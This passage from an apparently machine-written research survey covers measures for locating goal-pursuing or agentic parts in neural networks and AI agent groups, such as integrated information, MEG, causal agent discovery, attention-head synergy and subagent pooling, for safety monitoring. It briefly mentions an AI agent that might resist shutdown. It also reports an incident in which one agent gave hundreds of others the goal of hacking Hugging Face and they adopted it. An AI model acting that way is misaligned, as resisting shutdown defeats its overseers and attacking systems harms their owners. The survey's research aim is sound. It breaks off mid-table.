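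*Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* shows that the integrated unit also depends on coupling strength in infinite, uniformly connected networks, which makes it less likely that the shifting boundary in the sensor-motor model is a result of the model's small size. At a critical point, integrated information grows without limit both for the system alone and for the system combined with its environment, and whichever grows faster marks the boundary. The calculation required modifying the standard method, which treats units outside the candidate system as random noise and can produce false peaks away from the critical point.

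A stronger test would put two evolved animats and their maze into one unlabelled set of variables and check whether a search recovers both animats. Two of the eight-unit animats have 16 units even without the maze, too many to compute exact causal Φ in practice, so the test would need an observational measure. The maze experiment suggests that this measure might group sensors that face the same wall.

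## Testing whether an integrated part pursues a goal

Even a search that recovered two animats from an unlabelled set of variables would not show that either pursues a goal. None of the partition measures refers to a goal, so a thermostat, an exclusive-or gate and a planner can all get the same score. One way to add a goal is to measure how much a cut harms a system's survival or success, rather than how many bits it destroys. Another is to test whether a goal explains the behaviour of a part that a partition search has found. Some researchers instead test whether the members of a group jointly carry information about a shared outcome, or define subagents by their beliefs.

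### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, make the cut between a system and its environment:

1. Start from the joint distribution of the system's state $X_0$ and the environment's state $Y_0$.
2. Replace it with the product $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$. Each side keeps its own statistics, but the system no longer has any information about its environment.
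3. Run the real and the scrambled version forward to a later time $\tau$ under the same dynamics.
4. Compare how well the system has persisted in each.

They measure persistence, which they call viability, by the negative entropy of the system's state. An organism can stay alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms, and high entropy means that it has probably left that fraction. The value of the information is therefore

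$$\Delta V = H(\hat X_\tau) - H(X_\tau)$$

where the hat marks the scrambled version. Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble within a year, so the value is low for a rock. It is also low for a hurricane over the next hour, as long as the new location also has warm water and cool air. But birds that have hidden food and remember where will often starve in a random forest, so their information has a high value.

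In a worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and walks towards it. It eats as soon as it comes within one place of the food, and dies if it goes too long without eating. It starts with $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits of information about the food's location. After scrambling, its target is independent of that location. If the food is in one of the three middle places, the agent still eats at once. If the food is at one end, the agent finds it only when its target is on the same side, which has a probability of 2/5. It therefore misses the food in $2/5\times 3/5 = 24\%$ of cases, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert put the value of the information at about 22.1 bits.

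Some of the 2.32 bits make no difference to survival. To find out how many matter, they also scramble partially, by merging environmental states so that the system cannot tell them apart. Merging the three middle places costs the agent nothing, and leaves

$$2\times\tfrac15\log_2 5+\tfrac35\log_2\tfrac53\approx 1.37\text{ bits}$$

The agent's *semantic information* is the least information it can keep without any change in its viability. A second version of the measure leaves the starting state unchanged and scrambles what the system learns at each step. This version suits a bacterium that finds food by sensing chemicals as it swims.

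Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest finding agents automatically by choosing the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that give the most semantic information. They leave this search for future work, and the choice of starting distribution could lead it to pick out things that aren't agents. Suppose the objects are ice cubes in freezers and pebbles on a beach. Scrambling which objects are in which place puts some of the ice on the beach, where it melts, so the information has a positive value, although neither ice nor pebbles pursue a goal.

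### Swapping activations between runs

Persistence is a poor standard for most AI systems. A trained network does not decay when it fails at its task, and a program that always crashes into the same fixed state has zero entropy, and so the highest possible viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the analyst chooses the viability function, and argue that nearly any goal requires a system to keep existing. The probability of still running would be a reasonable viability function for an AI agent that might resist shutdown. In other cases, task success seems more useful.

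In a neural network, one can make a similar cut by replacing a part's activations with its activations from another run. Suppose a network has to reach food in one of two rooms, and one part stores which room has the food. If that part's activations come from a random other run, it indicates the wrong room half the time, so success could fall from 100% to 50%. Setting the activations to zero would also remove the information, but it could give the rest of the network an input that never normally occurs. Swapping preserves the distribution of the part's activations, though their combination with activations in the rest of the network may still be unusual.

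This test needs a candidate part and a measure of success. It would wrongly accept any part that success depends on, including one that only relays an image from a camera. It could also reject a real agent that has a backup elsewhere in the network, because swapping the agent's activations would not reduce performance. A bigger problem for safety is that the test uses the analyst's measure of success in place of the part's own goal. A part with an unrelated goal would score zero. A part that worked against the task would have a negative score, because swapping its activations would improve performance, so strongly negative scores deserve as much attention as positive ones.

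### Predicting choices from a utility function

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes four steps:

1. Model the system as a network of variables, with arrows for direct causal influence.
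2. Choose which variables $D$ might be decisions, and a utility function $U$ that they might serve.
3. For each average utility the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. The resulting set $\Pi_U$ contains a prediction for every level of competence, so the system does not have to be a perfect optimiser.
4. Find the policy in $\Pi_U$ that best predicts the system's actual choices, and subtract the accuracy of random guessing.

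With $\pi$ for the actual policy, $\text{Pa}_D$ for the variables that directly influence a decision and $|D|$ for its number of options,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{q\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_D\Big[\log q(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log\tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big]$$

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability. If it always goes to the cheese, the goal of getting cheese predicts its choice perfectly, and MEG is 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 80%, and MEG is $1+0.8\log_2 0.8+0.2\log_2 0.2\approx 0.28$ bits. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because avoiding an outcome counts as much as seeking it. If the mouse's choice cannot affect whether it gets the cheese, MEG is 0.

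When the utility function is unknown, the analyst can search a class of functions, such as those that a small neural network can represent, for the one with the highest MEG. The search may miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound. The analyst also needs access to the environment, not just recordings, to find out what other policies would have achieved.

MEG depends heavily on the choice of target variables. For example, an exclusive-or gate can have two fair coin tosses as inputs. If the utility may depend only on the gate's output, no utility function predicts the output better than chance, and MEG is 0. If it may also depend on the inputs, a function that rewards the correct output predicts the gate perfectly, and MEG is 1 bit. Any deterministic system can get the maximum score this way. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards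 its own text would therefore not be very informative. Conversely, a system can score close to zero if its goal concerns a variable that isn't among the targets.

A thermostat passes the test even with a sensible target. If the room is too cold or too warm with equal probability, and the right heater setting always corrects it, the goal of a comfortable room predicts every setting, and MEG is 1 bit. The maximum is higher for systems that make more choices, so a high score does not establish planning. A competent planner that makes ten moves with four options each can score up to 20 bits, but so can a thermostat that makes twenty decisions.

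### Changing what actions do

The causal test in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem. It counts a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change the rule it uses to choose them. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

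Their example is a mouse on ice. It chooses left or right, moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, while choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.25, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change should choose left. Moving the cheese has the same effect.

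Kenton and colleagues treat the decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese as *mechanisms*, which determine how the ordinary variables depend on one another. They change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed and check whether the decision rule changes. To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, they make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese. They prove that this procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally, so it may miss an agent that adapts slowly or badly.

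Under this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it does not change its behaviour if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, though the thermostat together with its designers is. Most policies learned by reinforcement learning are also fixed after training, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent instead. Language models are a partial exception, because they can often adapt within a conversation when a tool starts to work differently. A partition search on a trained network could never find the training process, which is not among the recorded variables. The test also leaves out fixed planners, which can still do harm by pursuing a goal.

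MacDermott and colleagues object that the answer depends on which variables one calls mechanisms, since the same causal model can be written with or without them. In Sokoban, for example, adding a wall changes what a push does, and the trained network prunes routes that run into walls. If the layout of the walls counts as a mechanism, the planner adapts to it and may pass the test, whereas if the layout is an ordinary input, the planner only follows the same fixed policy in a new situation.

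### A second stage after the partition search

The table applies each test to three systems that a partition measure could confuse. Success for the thermostat means a comfortable room.

| System | Swapping its state between runs | MEG | Adapting to changed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Success falls | High | No, unless the system includes its designers |
| Exclusive-or gate | Success falls if the task uses its output | Zero or high, depending on the target | No |
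| Fixed planner | Success falls | High | No, unless the system includes its training or the wall layout counts as a mechanism |

No single column separates the planner from the other two in every case, so it makes sense to combine the tests. A two-stage procedure might work as follows:

1. Search for integrated sets with a partition measure. Keep nested candidates and those that score almost as well as the best.
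2. For each candidate, treat the variables through which it influences the rest of the system as its decisions, and the outside variables that influence it as its observations.
3. Choose targets outside the candidate, such as whether a box is in place or a file still exists.
4. Find the utility function over those targets that best predicts the decisions, and measure its accuracy on new data.
5. Change what the decisions do, and check whether the same utility function still predicts them.

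Random sets of the same size and an untrained copy of the network would be useful controls. The last step is similar to MacDermott and colleagues' suggestion that applying MEG under interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that only fit a particular set of situations. This step would also expose the thermostat, which would keep switching on its heater in a cold room even after the heater had been changed to a cooler.

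The first stage saves a lot of computation. The simplest version of Kenton and colleagues' method tests every ordered pair of variables under every setting of the others. This takes up to 480 comparisons for three ordinary variables and their three mechanisms, all binary, and about 100 million for ten of each. More efficient methods exist, but testing every subset of a large network this way would still be impractical. However, the second stage never tests an agent that the first stage missed. If the first stage used causal Φ, for example, it would miss every feedforward agent.

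The stages may also give different counts of agents. Kenton and colleagues' method merges agents that share a utility function, such as a robot and the person it assists, even if a partition search finds two separate sets. Such a mismatch suggests a team with a common goal. The method also finds two agents in an actor-critic program but only one when the analyst uses coarser variables.

A goal may also come from outside the candidate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which one AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they adopted it. For systems that follow instructions, MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the target variables. Otherwise, an agent that pursues a different goal in each run may appear to have no goal.

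### Whether the goal belongs to the system

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with technical problems. For example, if there is no cheese, wandering is as good a strategy as any, so a mouse that is looking for cheese may behave exactly like one that is not. MEG is zero for both, which fairly reflects the evidence but does not show what either mouse would do if there were cheese.

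The main objection is that the same behaviour fits many descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now or to save the cheese for later. Which of these counts as its goal depends on how the observer chooses to describe the behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated this problem using the optimal policy for a small grid with four goal squares. The policy's MEG was 18.9 nats for the reward it was optimal for, but 35.4 nats for a utility function fitted to its behaviour. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the true one did. The utility function with the highest score is therefore not necessarily the one a system was built or trained to maximise.

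The behaviour of language models can be just as ambiguous. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an open model from OpenAI to walk to a goal square in a grid. When they added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. One could describe this as a second goal, or as a habit learned from games in which keys open doors.

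Looking inside the system helps only partly. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals have no unique internal signature. This is weak evidence about planners, because the networks were far simpler and raw weights are hard to classify. Arghal and colleagues had more success with activations. They recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the planned moves, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with the map. Such maps can help distinguish a missing goal from a lack of ability, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the agent's map.

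Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the observer has to choose where the system's boundary lies, which variables could be the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C "pursues" the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C. A partition search can inform the choice of boundary, but its result still depends on the variables and timescale the observer chooses.

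The best reply is that a result can depend on a description without being arbitrary. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but observers who use the same frame will agree on the speed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar point about goals, which is that a formal measure makes the set of candidate objectives explicit. Researchers can also compare descriptions. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose between them, and an experimenter can test whether a mouse wants cheese or just food by offering it bread. Such tests only separate the descriptions that someone has thought of, and, as *The Veto Variable* acknowledges, a good fit does not prove that the objective is the system's own. But people searching for dangerous subsystems mainly need to predict what a part will do in new situations, and a goal description that keeps predicting this well is useful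 whether or not it is unique. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers make their assumptions clear.

They also raise a more practical objection, which applies to groups. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Modelling this requires game theory, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Testing members of a large group of AI agents one by one would avoid this growth, but it would treat the other agents as a fixed environment even though they react to the one being tested.

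### Distance from an ideal agent

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, avoids choosing a separate goal for each system by comparing every system with one ideal agent. The ideal agent balances curiosity, which concerns the errors in its predictions, with empowerment, which is the most information that its actions $A$ can carry about its later sensor readings $S'$:

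$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

To compare the system with the ideal agent, one first finds a reward function for which the system's behaviour would be optimal. One then standardises this reward and the ideal agent's reward to remove differences that don't affect which behaviour is best. By this measure, the smaller the distance between the two standardised rewards, the more agency the system has.

This measures something different from MEG. A thermostat seeks neither novelty nor control over its future, so it would presumably be far from the ideal even though a simple goal predicts everything it does. The same could be true of the Sokoban planner. Conversely, a system that explores and keeps its options open for no further purpose would count as an almost perfect agent. The measure may therefore be better suited to finding parts that seek power in general, and Kapelko argues that standard examples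 of power-seeking, such as acquiring resources and avoiding interference, are forms of empowerment.

The proposal also still depends on the observer's choices. Abel and colleagues point out that many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, and standardising does not settle which one to use. The ideal is also not yet fully specified. Kapelko describes curiosity in one place as minimising prediction error and in another as a reward for prediction error. An agent that followed the first description could sit in a dark, quiet room where nothing surprising happens.

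## Measurements inside a single language model

Nobody appears to have used a partition measure to locate a goal-pursuing part of a language model. Researchers have used a model's hidden states to recover teams of agents described to it, but those teams are not parts of the network. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) avoids Φ because of the computation it requires, and instead trains a model to increase a quantity that is easier to compute and is calculated for each token.

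The closest work maps synergy between *attention heads*, the components of a transformer layer that collect information from earlier positions in the text. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) found that synergy is concentrated in the middle layers and that the most synergistic heads matter more for performance than other heads.

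### Ranking attention heads by synergy

The method has five steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and let it generate 100 tokens.
2. At each token, record the size of every head's output, which is the length of its output vector. Each head becomes a series of 100 numbers.
3. Apply integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to every pair of heads, with one token as the time step. Synergy is the amount $S\to S$ and redundancy is the amount $R\to R$.
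4. Average both amounts over all prompts, and then over all the pairs that include a given head.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. They measured heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite they instead measured *experts*, blocks of the network that the model uses only for some tokens. In each model the middle layers were the most synergistic, and the first and last layers the most redundant. Their method came from a study of the human brain that had found a similar contrast between association areas and the areas for sensing and movement.

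In Pythia-1B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, the ranks looked random at first and the peak in the middle layers formed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce this pattern.

Because the method uses ranks, it shows where synergy is highest relative to redundancy, but not how much synergy there is. Some head always ranks first, even in a model where redundancy exceeds synergy in every pair.

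### Damaging and training the synergistic heads

To find out whether the ranking matters for behaviour, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads (or experts) one after another, starting with the most synergistic. They compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model on the same text. In all four models tested, the probabilities changed more with this order than with a random one.

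They also added random noise to the weights of selected heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic quarter of the heads. It fell less for random heads, and least for the most redundant ones.

In the last experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher MATH accuracy than training a random half (Hedges' $g\approx1.4$) or the redundant half ($g\approx5.0$). With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference. They suggest that supervised training mostly leads a model to memorise, which any part of the network can do, while reinforcement learning leads it to generalise, which depends on synergy.

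Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages divided by the spread between runs. A $g$ of 5.0 means the runs hardly overlap, but the gain in accuracy could still be modest. There were only five runs per condition, so an approximate 95% confidence interval for the $g$ of 1.4 extends from about 0 to 2.8.

These experiments also don't establish that the heads matter because they are synergistic. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads presumably come from the whole model, so damaging or training any middle-layer heads might have a similar effect. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would test this.

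### One diffuse region

Even if synergy is the reason, the synergistic core is a poor candidate for an agentic subsystem. The method ranks heads but does not identify a boundary, so the investigator chooses the cutoff, which was the top quarter of heads in the noise experiment and the top half in the fine-tuning experiment. If the middle layers contained two subsystems with different goals, the heads of both could rank highly, and the ranking would not separate them.

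The pairwise values could in principle reveal separate groups. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used them as link weights in two networks, one for synergy and one for redundancy. They compared the networks' *global efficiency*, which is high when short, strong paths connect every pair of nodes, and their *modularity*, which is high when links fall mostly inside groups. In every model they examined, the synergy network had higher efficiency and the redundancy network had higher modularity. So synergy marks one diffuse region, while the redundancy network divides into groups of heads that carry the same information and may be doing the same job.

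The measurements also did not test for a goal. The model may use the heads that matter for mathematics problems in any difficult task, whatever its aim.

### Choices that could produce the pattern

The choice of redundancy function could explain much of this result. Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using minimum mutual information (MMI), but the study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's $I_{\min}$. Both functions yield synergy for two units that never interact, and this error is in the $S\to S$ term itself, which the ranking uses.

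Suppose the output sizes of two heads vary independently, but each tends to persist, so that a head's size at one token gives $a_1$ or $a_2$ bits about its own size at the next. Working through the sixteen amounts with MMI gives

$$R\to R = 0,\qquad S\to S = 2\min(a_1,a_2)$$

If both series are Gaussian and each has a correlation of 0.8 between successive tokens, then $a_1=a_2\approx0.74$ bits. The pair therefore scores about 1.47 bits of synergy and no redundancy. A head could rank as highly synergistic just because its output size changes slowly and independently of the others.

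This error would also produce the contrast between the two networks. If a link's weight depends only on how persistent its two heads are, all persistent heads have strong links to each other, which makes the network efficient but leaves it without groups. In the redundancy network, heads whose sizes rise and fall together would form groups. Real heads are not independent, so the error probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. Repeating the analysis with a function that gives independent sources zero redundancy would show how much of the pattern remains. The results of the damage experiments would hold whatever that analysis found, but they might show the importance of heads with slow, independent activity rather than the importance of synergy.

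Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that recording only the size of a head's output is another simplification. The output is a vector, and its direction carries most of the content. A head could switch from representing "left" to representing "right" without changing the size of its output, and the switch would not show up in the measurements. Size may also depend on superficial features of the text. All heads process the same token, so a comma or a number could change the size of many heads' outputs at once and make the heads look redundant.

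Measuring pairs of heads cannot reveal synergy that needs three heads at once. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) measures triples, using the positions that each head attended to most in 500 mathematics problems, and reports that every triple was redundant. But the estimates appear to reflect the sample size. Almost every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT, an older language model, shares 6.215 nats. This is $\ln 500$, the value for any two heads when neither head repeats a sequence of positions across the problems. It is therefore still unknown whether there is synergy among three or more heads.

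In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure, with MMI, to five models solving ten mathematics word problems. Synergy was again concentrated in the middle layers, so this pattern does not seem to depend heavily on the prompts. Removing synergistic heads from Gemma 3 12B again reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing redundant heads did the least harm. These results support the pattern but are not an independent check of the measure, because they rely on the same output sizes, the same pairs and a redundancy function with the same error.

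The prompts are a more serious limitation when searching for agents. None of the 60 prompts gives the model a long task, tools or an opponent. A part of the model that pursues a goal only in such situations would have been inactive during the recording.

### The choice of units

A transformer can be divided into neurons, heads, experts or whole layers. Both studies of synergy started with heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues left out the multilayer perceptrons, the other main component of each layer, which hold a large share of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues included them and found a different profile of synergy across the layers. With the perceptrons alone, synergy rose gradually towards the later middle layers, while adding attention produced a sharper peak.

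An attention head may not be a natural unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into simpler subcomponents and reports that those in the attention layers typically span several heads. An agentic subsystem could likewise use only part of each of several heads, so dividing whole heads into groups would not isolate it.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this idea by removing parts of recurrent networks trained on several tasks. In one task the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They looked for two parts such that removing the first harms only one task and removing the second harms only the other. On their index of this separation, the best result in one type of network was:

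| Allowed parts | Separation |
|---|---|
| Sets of neurons, chosen by their activity in each task | 0.00 |
| Sets of neurons, chosen by a trained search | 0.08 |
| Sets of directions after a rotation | 0.37 |
| Sets of directions after a more general linear map | 0.47 |

The two tasks used separate parts, but these parts were combinations of the same neurons. Saha and colleagues found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models. However, their method trains the rotation on examples of each function, so researchers must know both functions in advance. They would have no such examples when looking for an unlabelled agent.

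The search could instead choose the rotation that gives the weakest cut, and this is more meaningful when the parts must stay separate over time as well as at a single moment. At a single moment, any set of Gaussian variables can be rotated into its principal components, which are independent of one another, so some rotation always leaves no information shared across any cut. A rotation that also keeps the parts separate over time is harder to find.

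### Clustering the weights

An older approach looks for modules in the network's connections, without recording activity. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated the network as a graph, with each neuron as a node and the absolute weight between two neurons as the strength of their link. They divided the graph into 12 groups by spectral clustering and calculated the normalised cut. This value is about 11 for 12 equal groups with no structure, and lower when the modules are clearer.

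Uneven weights alone can create apparent clusters, so each network was compared with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Each of six large image classifiers was reliably more clusterable than 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. Smaller networks gave mixed results that depended on the training method. The task also mattered. Some networks had to add two digits shown side by side, which lets separate groups of neurons process each digit. Relative to shuffled copies, these networks had clearer modules than networks that saw two examples of the same digit.

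A cluster of weights need not have a function of its own. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues compared clusters with random groups of neurons of the same size in the same layer. For unusually many clusters, removal reduced accuracy more than removing random groups did, but the average effect was not always larger. The neurons in a cluster also tended to respond to the same features of an image, though not to the same class of object.

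*Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduces a training method that creates modules by giving each neuron a position in space and penalising long connections. This could make a network easier to search, but it doesn't help with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for groups of components in three Llama language models. They pruned the models on different datasets to find which components mattered for each skill, then linked components that mattered for the same skills. The resulting groups had distinct mixtures of skills, but the skills did not cluster by standard cognitive functions such as memory or language. Fine-tuning the group associated with a skill changed the weights more than fine-tuning a random set of the same size, without a clear gain in accuracy.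 So a well-defined group in a language model's graph may not function as a separate part, let alone one with a goal.

### Subagents as probability distributions

The methods so far assume that each part has its own units. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, drop this assumption. They define a subagent as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, such as the next token. An outcome's probability also expresses how much the subagent favours it. The model's own distribution is the *logarithmic pool* of its subagents:

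$$P(o)\propto\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ sum to 1. A subagent benefits from joining if the average of $\log P_i(o)$ is higher when outcomes follow the pool than when they follow its own distribution.

The central result is that, with three or more outcomes, all members of some groups strictly gain from a logarithmic pool. The table shows an example with two equally weighted subagents whose favourite outcome is A.

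| Distribution | A | B | C | Subagent 1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.52 bits |
| Subagent 2 | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.77 bits |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.46 bits |
| Ordinary average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.64 bits |

The pool raises subagent 1's score from −0.52 to −0.46 bits and, by symmetry, raises subagent 2's score by the same amount. The ordinary average lowers both scores. Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average can never raise some members' scores without lowering others'.

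With only two outcomes, two subagents that disagree cannot both gain, even from a logarithmic pool. The pool gives outcome A a probability between theirs. The subagent with the lower probability for A gains only if that probability is above one half, and the subagent with the higher probability gains only if its probability is below one half. These conditions cannot both hold, because the higher probability would have to be less than the lower one.

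These conditions determine which coalitions are possible, but they do not identify the subagents of a given model. Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents. With two equal weights, we can choose almost any $P_1$ and set $P_2\propto P^2/P_1$. A harmless model's output can therefore always be written as a pool of a malicious subagent and another that cancels it out. Requiring every member to benefit excludes some splits but does not leave a unique one, because members that strictly benefit still do so after small changes to the split.

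The theory also covers the *Waluigi effect*, the observation that training a model to have a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. If training gives more weight to a helpful persona but keeps the model's overall distribution almost unchanged, something else must offset the increase. If no other persona on the helpful side loses weight, an opposing persona must gain weight.

A further theorem compares two ways to make bad outcomes less likely when training can change the model only by a small fixed amount. Bringing out the opposing persona and then suppressing it can reduce their probability more, to first order, than only reinforcing the helpful persona, roughly because it gives training another direction in which to change the model. The theorem does not account for the risk of bringing out a harmful persona.

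Lee and colleagues stress that the personas are components of a probability model and need not correspond to a recognisable circuit or character in a trained network. Every subagent assigns a probability to every outcome, and several could use the same neurons, so there may be no cut between units that separates them. A transformer's final scores are a sum of contributions from its components, and any way of dividing that sum defines a logarithmic pool. Dividing it by head therefore gives a different set of subagents than dividing it by layer.

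Richard Ngo, one of the three, has a broader plan for finding subagents. The first step is to develop a mathematical theory of how subagents interact to form a larger agent, and the theorems on pooling are part of this step. The second is to search a network's weights and activations for the interaction patterns the theory predicts. Later steps would identify the behaviour associated with each subagent and monitor which ones are active, for example to detect lies. A model's output probabilities can always be split into subagents, so the second step requires the theory to make a falsifiable prediction about activations.

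## Measuring coordination from the behaviour of AI agents

The behaviour of a group of AI agents is easier to record than the internal activity of a model, because each agent's actions already form a separate series. Researchers first calculated Φ from this kind of series using people's actions.

In *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, Engel and Malone (2018) measured whole-minus-sum Φ in 68 groups of four people doing varied tasks, such as brainstorming and solving puzzles. They calculated Φ using only who was speaking in each fifth of a second for groups that talked face to face, and only who wrote each line for groups that typed. Φ had a correlation of 0.37 (p = 0.003) with collective intelligence, a score that summarises how well a group does across all the tasks. Without one borderline outlier, the correlation was 0.29. In the edit histories of 999 Wikipedia articles,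 the editors of better articles had higher Φ, after allowing for the number of editors and the number of edits per editor.

Engel and Malone acknowledge that simpler measures might predict performance just as well, and that they assumed without testing that the groups' statistics stayed constant. The Wikipedia calculation failed or gave an impossible value in 19.5% of cases, so they removed the least variable editors until the value became valid. They counted negative values as impossible, although redundancy among editors can cause them.

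### Ten agents and a hidden number

The most detailed study of this kind with AI agents is Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Ten agents play a game in which each guesses a whole number from 0 to 50 every round, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

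Agents that all reason alike will usually fail. In Riedl's example, the target is 55. If everyone guesses 5, the total is 50, which is too low, and if everyone then guesses 6, the total is 60, which is too high. The group can alternate between these totals forever. To win, some agents have to guess 5 while others guess 6. Human groups reliably solve the game by settling into different roles.

Riedl randomly assigned groups to three prompts:

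- *Plain.* The agent should use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range that the feedback still allows.
- *Persona.* The prompt also describes a character, such as a Serbian engineer who is fond of classical music.
- *Theory of mind.* The agent also has a persona, and should think about what the others might guess and adapt its own guess to complement theirs.

The main experiment had 200 groups per prompt, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. There were also 100 groups per prompt for each of four other models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3.

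### Three tests

All three tests start from an agent's deviation $X_k$, its guess minus an equal share of the target. The deviations sum to the group's error $V$, which serves as the macro signal, a single variable computed from the whole group. Riedl splits every variable into a high and a low half, and marks values from the next round with a prime.

The *practical criterion* compares how well the group's error predicts itself with how well the individual agents predict it:

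$$\Psi = I(V;V') - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_k;V')$$

A positive Ψ means that the current error carries more information about the next error than the sum of what the agents carry separately. Redundancy lowers Ψ sharply. If all ten agents switch between high and low exactly together, the current error provides 1 bit about the next error, but each agent does too, so Ψ is $1-10=-9$.

A group's *emergence capacity* is the median synergy over its 45 pairs of agents, and calculating it requires no macro signal. Each pair's synergy comes from partial information decomposition (PID), with the two agents' current deviations as sources and the pair's joint next state as the target. Riedl mainly used Williams and Beer's redundancy function, $I_{\min}$, and repeated the analysis with minimum mutual information (MMI).

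The *triplet test* calculates how much three agents jointly reveal about the group's next error, and how much of this the best pair among them misses:

$$I_3 = I(X_i,X_j,X_k;V'),\qquad G_3 = I_3 - \max_{\text{pairs}} I_2$$

Here $I_2$ is the information from a pair. If $G_3$ is positive for a triplet, no pair within it provides as much information as all three members together. The group's scores are the medians over all 120 triplets.

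Estimates from short games are biased upwards, so Riedl also calculated each score on shuffled copies of the game and subtracted the median of those values from the original score. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, with p-values from tests of whether the corrected scores are above zero.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
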